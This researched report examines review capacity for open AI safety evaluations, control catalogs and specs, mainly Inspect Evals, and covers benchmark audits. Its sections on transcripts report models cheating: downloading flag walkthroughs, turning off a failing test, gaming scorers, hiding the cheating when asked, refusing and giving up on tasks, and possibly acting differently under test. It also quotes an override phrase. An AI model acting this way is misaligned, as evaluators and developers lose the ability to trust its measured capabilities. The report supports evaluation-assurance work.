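# Peer review capacity for open AI safety evaluations, control catalogs and specifications

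## What open AI safety artifacts are and what review does for them

An open AI safety artifact is a published evaluation, control catalog or safety specification that people outside the publishing organisation may use, inspect and propose changes to. An evaluation, or eval, is a test of an AI model. A control catalog is a structured list of safeguards (called "controls" in security) that an organisation can adopt and that others can assess it against. A safety specification, or safety spec, is a written statement of how a model should behave. Any of these can contain mistakes, and much of the work of finding them falls to volunteers and people who do it alongside another job. A project's review capacity is the hours of competent checking available to it in a given period.

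### One example of each

Inspect Evals is a library of tests for language models. The tests run on Inspect, a free software framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI. UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* lists one of the tests, Cybench, as 40 professional-level challenges from capture-the-flag cybersecurity competitions. The organisers of these competitions hide a short secret string, the flag, inside a computer system with a weakness, and whoever exploits the weakness can read the flag.

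Like other evals, Cybench combines tasks, an environment and a scorer. The tasks are the 40 challenges. The environment is a sandbox, a sealed-off computer. According to Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, the model gets Kali Linux there, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. The scorer compares the string the model submits with the correct flag. Each run also leaves a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did, which anyone who doubts a score has to read. Errors can occur anywhere in this setup. A target machine may fail to start, a task description may omit an address the model needs, a scorer may reject the right flag because of a stray space, or a walkthrough on the web may reveal the answer.

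The *AI Governance Framework* (2026) is a control catalog that banks and technology firms write together in FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation. It lists risks and matching safeguards for financial institutions that use generative AI, and its third version came out on 26 October 2026. One entry, the *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework*, covers AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Under this entry, an agent should have access only to the tools and data that its job needs. For example, a customer service agent may read account information but may not move money.

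The entry then goes into technical detail, covering which programs an agent may start and why a filter on commands must check their content as well as their form. The commands `rm -rf ./build` and `rm -rf /` have the same form, but the first deletes one folder and the second tries to delete everything on the computer. By contrast, a draft outline from NIST (2026), the US standards institute, covers least privilege for predictive AI in little more than a paragraph. Two catalogs can therefore contain nominally the same control but give a reviewer very different amounts to check.

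OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company uses in training its models, probably has the most explicit rules for resolving conflicts of any safety spec. It ranks instructions by authority: root rules, which nobody can override, then system-level rules from OpenAI, developer instructions, user instructions, and finally guidelines, which context alone is enough to set aside. Under the rule "Follow all applicable instructions", a model collects every instruction that might bear on a request. It drops those that conflict with a higher level, those that a later message at the same level has replaced, and those that look like mistakes, and it follows the rest. For example, a user can lift the guideline against swearing by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. Quoted text and tool output have no authority by default, so the words "ignore all previous instructions" on a web page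 don't override anything.

OpenAI attaches worked examples to some of its rules. In one, from *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. A compliant model writes the plan. A model breaks the rule if it first stresses that the venture needs an ethical justification. A spec reviewer looks for requests where two careful readers of the spec would disagree about the right answer. These disagreements matter in practice because specs are also used to evaluate models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, and grading against an ambiguous rule is unreliable.

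### From issue to merge

Open projects of this kind mostly borrow their working habits from open source software. The files sit in a shared repository that anyone can read. Someone who notices a problem opens an issue, a public note describing it. To fix the problem, they or someone else submits a pull request, a proposed change to the files. A maintainer has the authority and the duty to accept, reject and repair contributions. Merging a pull request makes the change part of the project. When many reports arrive, someone first has to triage them, which means sorting them into valid, invalid, duplicate and urgent.

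Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, as it stood in May 2026, outlines the process for a bug fix. The contributor opened an issue, wrote the fix and tests for it, ran the eval on a few samples and, where relevant, read the transcripts. After the contributor submitted a pull request, a language model produced a first review, and contributors could expect a review of the pull request within a couple of days. The contributor was responsible for fixing whatever the reviewers raised. The maintainers warned that reviewers "aren't able to find and fix all issues".

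### Admission, defects and disputes

"Review" is the usual word for all of this, and it covers three jobs that need different things from the person who does them.

One use of review is deciding what to admit, which requires a reviewer to reach a yes or a no within a reasonable time. Inspect Evals has taken no new evaluation code into its own repository since 8 May 2026, according to its *About the Register*. Authors keep their code and submit a short file that points to it. Mechanical checks confirm that the code is public and that the entry refers to one fixed version. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then checks that the task exists and has a dataset and a scorer, that the description matches the code, and that running the code poses no obvious security risk. Inspect Evals recommends its guidelines on validity and scoring but does not require authors to follow them, so an eval can be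 admitted even if it measures the wrong thing.

There is no natural point at which to stop looking for defects. A defect is an error that makes an artifact measure, require or say something other than what its makers intended, and many defects cannot be detected from the score. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist*, written for the earlier process, had separate checks for the validity of an eval's name, dataset and scoring, in addition to a maintainer's reading of the code. Users also look for defects. Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that maintains the library, wrote in an autumn 2025 funding proposal that users who did not trust an implementation ran their own quality checks, which duplicated effort.

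Review's remaining job is to settle whether a reported defect really is a defect. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describe agents that were supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability in a server but instead crashed it with a generic denial-of-service attack. The scorer counted this as success. CAISI calls it cheating, because the agents used a gap between what the task was meant to measure and how it was built. But a contributor could reply that the task was to disable the server and the agents did so. Testing can't settle that disagreement, so someone with the authority to decide has to judge what the task was for.

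In the Inspect Evals register, an author who thinks a block is mistaken can appeal to the maintainers, who may waive an objection from Claude but not a failed mechanical check. OpenAI argues that publishing its spec helps people tell whether a surprising behaviour is "a bug or a feature", though its own staff approve the final wording.

These jobs also grow at different speeds. Admission work grows with the number of new submissions. Defect work grows with the number of artifacts already in use, because models, software dependencies and attackers' knowledge change even when an eval doesn't. Disputes grow with the number of reports, including bad ones.

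### Who reviews, and what they know

Volunteer review is unpaid checking by people who weren't assigned to do it. Practitioner review is checking by people who use such artifacts in their jobs, usually alongside other duties. Paid maintainers are a separate group, but people move between groups. For example, Inspect Evals' main senior engineer joined as a volunteer in July 2024 and became a contractor in January 2025.

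The volunteers around Inspect Evals are largely software engineers. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe five-week cohorts in which a technical project manager oversees five to ten volunteers, who verify each other's work in pairs. Because the manager organises the pairs, this departs somewhat from the definition of volunteer review. These reviewers know the code, and probably the paper behind the eval they have just rebuilt. But there is no reason to expect an engineer to catch a wrong answer in the library's multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, tests of aviation regulations or items from Thailand's national school examinations. Abbas and her co-authors write that judging the quality of an eval takes careful analysis and, in many cases, domain expertise.

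Practitioners know how results will be used. A government tester who runs an eval on hundreds of machines at once quickly learns where it breaks, and has a reason to care. Control catalogs depend on practitioners even more, because few other people know whether a safeguard is workable inside a bank. But the FINOS entry on least privilege covers trading limits and Linux kernel internals, and few practitioners can vouch for both.

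Paid maintainers know the library's conventions, its past decisions and which other evals a change might break. They also have the authority to merge changes. For Inspect Evals, the maintainers are contractors whom Arcadia Impact employs under a contract with UK AISI, according to Jay, the library's head of technology and standards. Anyone can contribute to the library, but a small team that depends mostly on one government client decides which contributions to accept.

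### Who relies on the result

In its proposal, Arcadia Impact named UK AISI, CAISI, METR (a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do) and the think tank RAND among the library's users. A UK AISI staff member wrote in a supporting statement that CAISI had built its version of Cybench from the public one. Hamin and Edelman confirm that CAISI runs Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) made of real software repairs. CAISI and UK AISI have also run cyber evaluations on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and used the results to compare it with other models.

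The link to the leading laboratories is less direct. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, UK AISI's announcement of the library, Allaire wrote that it included most of the benchmarks that frontier model developers commonly report. The laboratories therefore use many of the same tests, though a laboratory may well run them with its own code. If it does, a bug in the library's code would not affect its results, but an error in a public benchmark's questions still would. Evaluators can also depend on the framework underlying the library. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the independent evaluator Apollo Research explains its move to UK AISI's framework and lists as one drawback that outside maintainers may not put Apollo's needs first.

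Arcadia Impact wrote that organisations use many of the library's evals in high-stakes settings such as pre-release testing, a use the original authors did not have in mind. Some of this use is indirect, as when testers run a familiar public eval to confirm that their set-up works with a new model before the main exercise, or to check whether a strange result from a private test makes sense. A faulty eval does harm here too, because it can lead a team to trust a broken set-up or distrust a sound one.

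An unnoticed error in an evaluation can make a model look less or more dangerous than it is, and either can affect a developer's decision. Suppose a model can solve 20 of Cybench's 40 challenges (50%), and its developer adds stronger safeguards to any model that scores above 40%. If the target machines for six of those 20 challenges fail without an error message, the model scores 14 out of 40 (35%) and is released with the weaker safeguards. If the machines work but the model finds answers online to six challenges beyond its ability, it scores 65%, and the developer may restrict a model that is less dangerous than it looks. A crash would do less harm than either error because people would notice it.

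Sharing makes the problem worse. Abbas and her co-authors list one such risk of their own project: an error in a central library can spread to everyone who uses it. Two institutes that get the same wrong number from the same code may also mistake their agreement for confirmation. Catalogs carry a similar risk through certification. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) presents the Cloud Security Alliance's catalog of 247 control objectives, which an organisation can use to assess itself or to obtain a certificate from an outside auditor. If a control is badly worded, an auditor who faithfully applies it will certify the wrong thing.

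### When review is the bottleneck

Review is a bottleneck if a shortage of reviewing time keeps additional artifacts or contributors from producing more trustworthy artifacts. A long queue of pull requests does not prove that this is happening.

A little arithmetic makes the condition sharper. Let A be the number of new artifacts that arrive each month, h the hours it takes to check one well enough for its use, and H the hours of competent checking available. The project already holds S artifacts, and each needs u hours of upkeep a month. The number of new artifacts that the project can vouch for each month is then at most

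N = min(A, (H − uS) / h).

As a hypothetical example, a project has 100 hours of review time a month, each new eval takes ten hours to review, and each of its 120 existing evals needs half an hour of upkeep a month. Upkeep takes 60 hours, which leaves enough time to review four new evals. Receiving sixteen submissions instead of eight would lengthen the queue but not change how many get reviewed. If the library grows to 200 evals and the hours stay the same, upkeep takes all of them and the project can't review anything new. Contributors who submit evals without reviewing any make the shortage worse, and those who do review help only if they give more hours than their own submissions take up.

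The formula treats all competent hours as interchangeable, and two rival explanations are based on doubts about the supply behind H. The first is that expertise is scarce. Many people would gladly check a biosecurity eval, but hardly any of them could spot a wrong answer in it. The second is that incentives are weak. Enough people have the right knowledge, but checking other people's work earns them no money, credit or promotion, so they do something else. More paid time for current maintainers relieves a shortage of hours but does little for a shortage of biologists. Payment or credit helps if qualified experts are holding back, but not if there are too few of them.

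The people who run Inspect Evals have pointed to all of these causes at one time or another. They asked funders for more engineering hours, wrote that judging evals often takes domain expertise, and complained that people who write evals have too little incentive to do time-consuming quality checks.

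## What reviewing an evaluation takes, and when the queue grows

Inspect Evals is a useful case for measuring review work because its maintainers have published their procedure and some staffing figures. UK AISI, Canada's Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact launched the library in November 2024. UK AISI said at the launch that many organisations had been keeping their own versions of the same benchmarks, which led to duplicated work and a lack of peer review. Arcadia Impact's contract to manage the library began in January 2025. The library held more than 70 evals that July and more than 90 in September. Outsiders could submit evals for full review until May 2026, when the maintainers stopped taking new evaluation code.

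### One submission, step by step

Contributors usually submitted a port, meaning they had rebuilt someone else's published benchmark, typically a paper with some research code, to run on Inspect. A reviewer had to check whether the port did what the original did and whether the original measured what it was named for. Most of the review procedure dealt with the first question.

In the volunteer cohorts, the contributor wrote a Benchmark Development Plan before writing code. According to Abbas and colleagues, the plan covered the eval's scope, method and scoring, and how the contributor would verify the result. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed it. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* lists questions for such a design review. One is what score an agent would get by returning an empty string every time, which is an easy way to catch a scorer that rewards doing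 nothing. Another is whether models have probably seen the test questions in training. The contributor also planned a check for each part of the code, such as comparing the number of questions loaded with the number in the paper, or scoring a few answers by hand.

The manager and a peer then read the code as a draft pull request. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* gives a good idea of what they looked for. The scorer should usually trim stray spaces before it compares answers. The code should load a fixed version of the dataset so that later edits to the data don't change scores. If the eval limits the number of steps, a capable model should try the task to confirm that the limit is high enough to finish. Code that hits an error should normally crash rather than continue in a broken state.

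Evals that use a language model to judge other models' answers take more work to review. Inspect Evals advised anyone comparing systems with such a judge to start with 50 to 100 labels from human raters or a stronger judge, and to check whether the original judge's rankings agree with those labels. For a biosecurity eval, the human raters have to be biologists.

Automated tests of basic functions ran on every contribution, and contributors had to write tests for any custom tools and scorers. People still had to check by hand that the evaluation ran from start to finish, and repeat the check when the implementation changed. Abbas and her co-authors call the overhead substantial. In the cohorts, the paired volunteers ran each other's implementations on part of the data.

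Somebody also read the transcripts to confirm that a frontier model or a person could complete the tasks. By April 2026, Inspect Evals required a quality summary, a report on the eval's validity, and a written transcript analysis for each model tested. Contributors could limit the transcript analysis to 100 random samples. The maintainers recommended using AI agents to prepare these documents and described doing it by hand as "quite a lot of work". A human maintainer then reviewed the code within a few days and either suggested fixes or merged it.

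### Matching the published score

Contributors also had to run frontier models on the port and compare the scores with published ones. Abbas and colleagues give the tolerance as "+/-5% deviation", without saying whether they mean percentage points or percent. If a paper reports 60%, five percentage points allows 55% to 65%, while five percent allows 57% to 63%. For a published score of 10%, the ranges are 5% to 15% and 9.5% to 10.5%. A report template that Inspect Evals used in spring 2026 subtracts one accuracy from the other (0.600 minus 0.580 is 0.020). That fits percentage points better, but the 2025 rule may still have meant percent.

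A score outside the range led to an investigation. This happened fairly often, because benchmark papers tend to omit details such as the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are. A reviewer could spend hours on a discrepancy and find nothing wrong with the port.

Cost limits made the comparison noisier. Contributors were supposed to run the whole dataset where feasible, but they often ran a random subset, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data. Under the 2026 template, they were to run the full dataset or spend $5 on computing per model, whichever was cheaper.

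In the template's own example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60% right, with a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. If the port is perfect and the model's true score equals the published one, the measured score will still be more than five points off about 31% of the time by chance. If a bug in the port lowers the model's score by five points, the port will still pass almost half the time. To reduce false alarms to 5%, the contributor would need about 370 questions. If the rule meant five percent of the score rather than five percentage points, more than half of perfect ports would fail on 100 questions.

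Small subsets also miss rare defects. If 10 questions in a set of 500 are broken, a random 10% subset contains none of them about 35% of the time. When it contains one broken question, the score changes by at most two percentage points, too little to distinguish from noise in the comparison.

For agent evals, comparing a score with the published one can be nearly worthless. These evals often have few tasks, and a model may solve none of them. A score of zero matches a published zero whether the tasks are too hard or a tool is broken, so the maintainers required contributors to read the transcripts in such cases.

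### Five weeks, one manager

Most of these steps need a second person, and the five-week cohorts were one way to provide that person. Volunteers spent the first week on onboarding, then wrote and reviewed plans, opened draft pull requests, and finished with a final pull request and an evaluation report. Each cohort had one manager, who ran regular short meetings and tracked the volunteers' tasks on a shared board.

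This arrangement makes more time available for review as contributors join, since everyone who writes an eval also checks someone else's. The manager's time doesn't grow with the cohort. With 20 hours a week, for example, a manager could give five engineers four hours each, but ten engineers only two. When the cohort ended, the maintainers still had to look after the new evals.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that cohorts increased contributions while maintaining quality. That is plausible, but they don't compare the number of defects in cohort evals with the number in other evals. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for coordinating the volunteers, while UK AISI funded development and maintenance.

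### What transcripts show that code does not

Reading transcripts is probably the hardest part of review for volunteers to make time for, but it is the only way to find some of the most serious errors.

In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its private cybersecurity tasks. Nine models had each attempted 71 tasks ten times. Staff first read a selection of failed attempts from ten of the tasks. They then counted messages and tool calls across all the transcripts, searched for telltale phrases, and used a language model to label individual messages in a subset.

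The worst problem involved a model that UK AISI calls B4. About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually sent these refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scorer was correct to count the attempts as failures, so a person reading the code would have found nothing to fix. But UK AISI could not tell whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it had never tried, so its pass rate may have greatly understated its ability.

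Other models gave up less obviously. Some made a first attempt and then asked the user for help, or announced that the task was impossible. Three of them called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that they were told to call one every turn. UK AISI doesn't know how many more tasks these models would have solved with better prompts. The newest model from each developer rarely gave up like this, though 31% of one such model's transcripts contained a warning that the request violated the developer's usage policy.

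CAISI found the opposite error, successes that should not have counted. It distinguishes solution contamination, in which a model gets hold of the answer, from grader gaming, in which a model satisfies the scorer without doing the intended task. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports that models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of transcripts on Cybench and at least 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit known software vulnerabilities. On SWE-bench Verified, the minimums were 0.1% for looking up answers and 0.2% for gaming the tests.

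CAISI reports, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough from the web during a Cybench task, searched it for the letters that begin a flag, and submitted what it found. It also reports that on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but turned off the check instead.

A careful reader of the code could have prevented some of this. Internet access is a visible setting, and in another case CAISI found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could open. But how much a loophole matters depends on the model. CAISI checked more than ten models on Cybench and found only o3 and GPT-5 solving challenges with answers from the web. An eval can therefore pass a sound review and become faulty when a more capable model comes out, even if nobody has changed the eval.

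Transcripts can also reveal clues in the environment that the model is being tested. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions AgentHarm, an evaluation in Inspect Evals that tests whether safeguards stop agents from carrying out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark". A model that noticed this could have behaved better than it otherwise would have.

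### How much reading is enough

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that reading transcripts by hand can take prohibitively long and that spot checks may miss rare behaviour.

Many of UK AISI's transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word transcript takes 40 minutes to read. At that length, a random sample of 100 would take 67 hours, and all 6,390 would take 4,260 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Transcripts from multiple-choice evals are far shorter, so long reading times are mainly a problem for reviewers of agent evals.

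Reading 100 transcripts may not be enough to find cheating. If cheating succeeds in 0.3% of attempts, as on Cybench, a random sample of 100 has a 74% chance of containing no case. A reviewer would need to read about 1,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But at CVE-Bench's rate of 4.8%, 100 transcripts would almost certainly include a case.

Reviewers can do better than sampling transcripts at random. Dubois and colleagues, who include staff from UK AISI, CAISI and METR, suggest checking successes that took suspiciously few steps, attempts that nearly ran out of steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They also suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts. On CVE-Bench, several models used the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so reading one success from each task would probably reveal more loopholes than reading the same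 number of successes at random.

Language models can do much of the first reading. UK AISI paid about £30 to scan 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 for each kind of statement, far less than paying people to read them. A keyword search is even cheaper but unreliable. Dubois and her co-authors searched for refusals by looking for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", and missed clear refusals that were worded differently.

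According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, several reviewer models each received the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat, the score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence in any cheating it found from 1 to 10, and CAISI averaged the ratings. Early versions raised many false alarms on Cybench-style challenges, where flags can be hidden in many legitimate ways. Giving the reviewer models the official solutions helped a lot. People still checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

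So the tools replace much of the reading, but people must still judge the flagged cases, and there may be many. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). Asking the models afterwards helped little, because they did not consistently admit to cheating.

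UK AISI says its staff manually review transcripts for all the capability results it publishes and that, to the best of its knowledge, none of these results includes successful cheating. It also says the extra checking slows its work. Such checking would probably slow a volunteer project too, since it slows a government institute with paid staff.

### The arithmetic of a queue

How much delay a shortage of hours causes depends on how much work comes in. Let C be the hours of review capacity in a period, L the hours of new work that arrive in that period, and S the average hours that one item takes. (C is what the earlier formula called H. S is now a length of time and no longer the number of artifacts.)

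If L is greater than C, the backlog grows by L − C hours every period. Reordering the queue changes who waits but doesn't stop the growth.

If L is less than C, reviewers can keep up on average, but items still have to wait because they arrive unevenly. A reviewer can't use a quiet Tuesday to review a pull request that arrives on Thursday. The simplest model of this has one reviewer, submissions that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around S. A busy reviewer finishes C/S items per period, and L/S new ones arrive. The mean time from an item's arrival to its completion is one divided by the difference:

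T = 1 / (C/S − L/S) = S / (C − L) periods.

Delay therefore depends on the spare hours, C − L. Losing a third of a team's capacity can make its delays several times as long.

According to Arcadia Impact's autumn 2025 funding proposal, the maintainers set response targets after users and contributors complained about slow responses. They aimed to give a first response to a pull request within three days and follow-up responses within 24 hours. They also aimed to respond to bug reports within three days, usually by fixing the bug. From past data, they estimated that meeting these targets more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of software engineers' time, and they expected to have fewer than 45.

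The proposal doesn't state the period. It was probably a week, because the project had funding for 1.2 full-time staff, which at 37.5 hours a week each comes to exactly 45 hours.

The 68 hours are the capacity needed to respond on time, including some slack for busy days. They don't measure incoming work, so they don't show that the backlog had to grow by 23 hours per period. Arcadia Impact didn't say how much work was coming in, so the table covers several values of L, with reviews that take four hours each.

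| Incoming work, L (hours) | Mean time with 68 hours | Mean time with 45 hours | How many times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.11 periods | 0.27 periods | 2.5 |
| 40 | 0.14 periods | 0.80 periods | 5.6 |
| 44 | 0.17 periods | 4 periods | 24 |
| 50 | 0.22 periods | no limit: backlog grows by 5 hours per period | – |

With 40 hours of incoming work, the mean time to completion is 5.6 times as long at 45 hours of capacity as at 68. The ratio doesn't depend on how long each review takes, but it depends heavily on L.

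We can also work backwards from the 68 hours to roughly estimate the incoming work. In this model, the chance of finishing an item within t periods is 1 − e^(−(C − L)t/S). If the period is a five-day week and the target is to finish 80% of items within three working days, the team needs about 2.7 × S spare hours. If a review takes four hours, that is 11 spare hours, which leaves about 57 hours for incoming work, and with only 45 hours of capacity the backlog would keep growing. If a review takes ten hours, the team needs 27 spare hours, which leaves about 41 hours for incoming work, and 45 hours would be just enough to keep the queue stable. This is a rough guide because the real target for pull requests covered the first response and a real team has several reviewers. Still, it suggests that the expected capacity was somewhere between very tight and clearly too little.

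The formula also shows why a maintainer who is judged on response times has a strong reason to skip the transcripts. With ten submissions a week at four hours each and 45 hours of capacity, the mean time to completion is 0.8 weeks. If reviewers halve the time they spend on each submission, S falls to two hours, L falls to 20, and the mean drops to 0.08 weeks. If they instead add an hour of transcript reading to each, L rises to 50 and the queue grows without limit.

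### The shortage of autumn 2025

Arcadia Impact had asked UK AISI to increase the project's staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to 3.0. Instead, budget constraints and a new requirement to include VAT, a 20% tax, cut it to 1.2. The contract for September to November was worth £53,000. Arcadia Impact asked for another $50,000 on Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, to cover the gap while it looked for a wider group of funders. This would bring the budget to £90,000 and pay for about 3.0 full-time staff. Without it, Arcadia Impact would have to cut either managers' or engineers' time, and it warned that cutting engineers' time would essentially halt most reviews and bug fixes.

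Marius Hobbhahn contributed $10,000, and Neel Nanda completed the funding with $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over in the longer term, and Hobbhahn suggested support of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

The predicted slowdown was therefore based on a budget that the project didn't end up with. People who had already contributed described quick reviews. Jay Chooi, from Harvard's AI safety student group, said in a statement for the proposal that reviews usually came within 24 hours. Anthony Duong reported that maintainers had reviewed five of his six pull requests within three business days. That is 83%, slightly above the 80% in the maintainers' own calculation, though six is a very small sample.

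Arcadia Impact collected these statements to support a funding request, and people who had given up on the project were probably less likely to send a statement. But there is similar evidence elsewhere. In *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, Duong later counted 25 merged pull requests in Inspect Evals over seven months of work on Inspect projects, five of them unpaid. *Fit testing AI benchmarking* is a former iOS engineer's account of adding MORU Bench, a test of moral reasoning under uncertainty, in early 2026. The project took less than three weeks, including the review, which Jay did himself.

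I think the maintainers kept replying quickly by leaving other work undone. In the proposal, they said they had no capacity for proactive work to make sure evals met users' requirements. They had asked users for feedback that September, and six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI replied in detail. The problems they reported included evals that crashed, badly configured tools, and undetected reward hacking (a model gaming the scorer). An update to Hugging Face's software had stopped some evals from working, and other updates could change how an eval behaved without anyone noticing. Problems like these enter the queue only when somebody reports them, so the maintainers can reply to a contributor within a day even if they have no time to look for such problems themselves.

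## Defects found in benchmarks after release

An audit is a systematic search for defects in an artifact after its release. Audits give a better idea of how many defects a benchmark has than its review queue does, because the queue can be short even when there are many defects. In recent years, several groups have audited the benchmarks that AI companies quote when they announce new models.

### An audit of 168 benchmarks

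*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, May 2026) reports the largest audit, in which Claude checked 34,285 tasks one at a time with a tool called Auto Benchmark Audit. For each task, Claude read the instructions, the files, and the tests or answer key. It then imagined five experienced people in the field who saw only the instructions, and judged whether most of them would produce an answer that the scorer accepts. Claude recorded a major issue if no amount of expertise could make up for what the task left out or got wrong, and a minor issue if an expert could resolve the problem with some investigation. A task that was clear but very hard counted as clean.

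The tasks came from 168 benchmarks, some from the release reports of leading models and the rest from papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Claude found major issues in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Of the nine domains, safety and alignment had the highest rate of major issues, at 42.2%, followed by medicine at 41.5%. Mathematics had the lowest, at 13.2%.

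The researchers sort the issues into three classes. One class, instruction defects, consists of prompts that omit or garble something the scorer requires. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line jobs, the model must run Windows 3.11 in an emulator and let other programs send keystrokes to the emulator. The test looks for the emulator's control channel at a specific file path that the prompt doesn't give.

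Environment defects are mismatches between the prompt and the model's computer. For example, a prompt may include instructions to inspect a project's history with a program that isn't installed. One Terminal-Bench task relied on a live YouTube link until the maintainers copied the video into the task.

Evaluation defects make the scorer reject right answers or accept wrong ones. A question in MMMU-Pro, a test of image understanding, shows Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* and asks what kind of place he painted it for. The answer key gives a royal palace, but he painted it for the convent of San Marco in Florence, so a model that recognises the fresco loses the point.

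Evaluation defects are more common where grading requires judgment. In mathematics, where a program can usually compare a number with the key, 65% of the major issues were in the instructions. The evaluation accounted for 51% of the issues in safety benchmarks and 57% in retrieval benchmarks, which test whether a model can find and use documents. Wang and colleagues explain that answers in these two domains often have several parts, so benchmark authors grade them with a language model or a detailed rubric. The model can misread an answer, and the rubric can omit a valid one. An exact comparison can still fail, as with the fresco, but only if the key is wrong or the format too strict. This explanation is plausible, but the domains differ in many other ways and the researchers didn't test it separately.

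### The 42% figure for safety

The 42.2% figure rests on Claude's judgement alone, because nobody checked the safety findings by hand. The right answer on safety questions is also often debatable. Wang and colleagues had people review a sample of 86 findings, and the reviewers fully agreed with 73% of the major ones. But the sample came from 12 benchmarks of coding, mathematics, finance, web browsing and similar skills, none of which tested safety.

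In the researchers' counts for each benchmark, seven of the 22 safety benchmarks account for about three quarters of the tasks with major issues. Without those seven, the rate falls to about 19%, below the average for all domains.

Some of the seven hardly belong in the comparison. BenchmarkCards, where Claude found major issues in 197 of 200 entries, is a collection of documentation about other benchmarks. PrefCleanBench, where Claude found them in 115 of 116, compares ways of cleaning training data. Almost anything of this kind will probably fail a test of whether a developer could pass from the prompt alone.

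The rates are much lower for some evals that do test dangerous behaviour. OS-Harm, which tests whether agents that operate a computer cause harm, had major issues in 8 of 110 tasks (7%). DeceptionBench had major issues in 12 of 150 (8%) and minor issues in another 83. The average for the domain is a poor guide to any particular safety eval, so anyone who relies on one should look at its own audit results.

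### Ten agent benchmarks and a checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a smaller, earlier audit that relied on people and experiments, introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for tests in which a model acts over many steps. The checklist has three parts. Task validity means that a model should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scorer should report success if and only if the model succeeded. The third part covers how a benchmark's makers report results and known flaws.

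The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flawed scoring and seven had flawed tasks, so at least four had both. All ten had shortcomings in reporting. These are counts of benchmarks with at least one flaw, so they aren't comparable with the 2026 audit's figure, which is a share of tasks.

Experiments showed that a single flaw can greatly distort a benchmark's scores. τ-bench tests customer service agents, and some of its airline customers make impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the booking unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also gets credit. Such an agent scored 38%, more than one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share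 of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random inputs missed important cases.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, the cybersecurity benchmark on which CAISI later found agents cheating. This reduced the benchmark's overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result.

Some of these flaws could have been found quickly. The Inspect Evals design review includes a check of what an empty answer would score, and anyone who had run that check on τ-bench would have seen the problem in an afternoon. The benchmark's developers probably missed it more because they didn't think to run this check than because they lacked time for review.

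### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified got more review before release than most benchmarks. OpenAI hired software developers to screen candidate tasks, and the benchmark contains the 500 that passed. Hidden tests check whether a model has repaired the software.

Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models could pass 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks with incorrect fixes because the tests missed important cases. They also report that weak tests made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

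To measure the effect on scores, Wang and colleagues dropped every task in which Claude found an issue after it had also read transcripts of agents' attempts. The leading agent's score rose from 79.2% to 90.8%, or to 84.1% when they dropped only tasks with major issues. With the stricter filter, the top three agents kept their places, but some lower-ranked agents moved by as many as eight. These changes may not be due only to the issues, because dropping tasks that are merely hard also raises scores.

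OpenAI eventually stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tests and contamination (models had seen tasks or solutions in training). More reviewers could have caught more of the faulty tests but could have done little about contamination, since the tasks come from public projects and developers kept training models on new data after the review.

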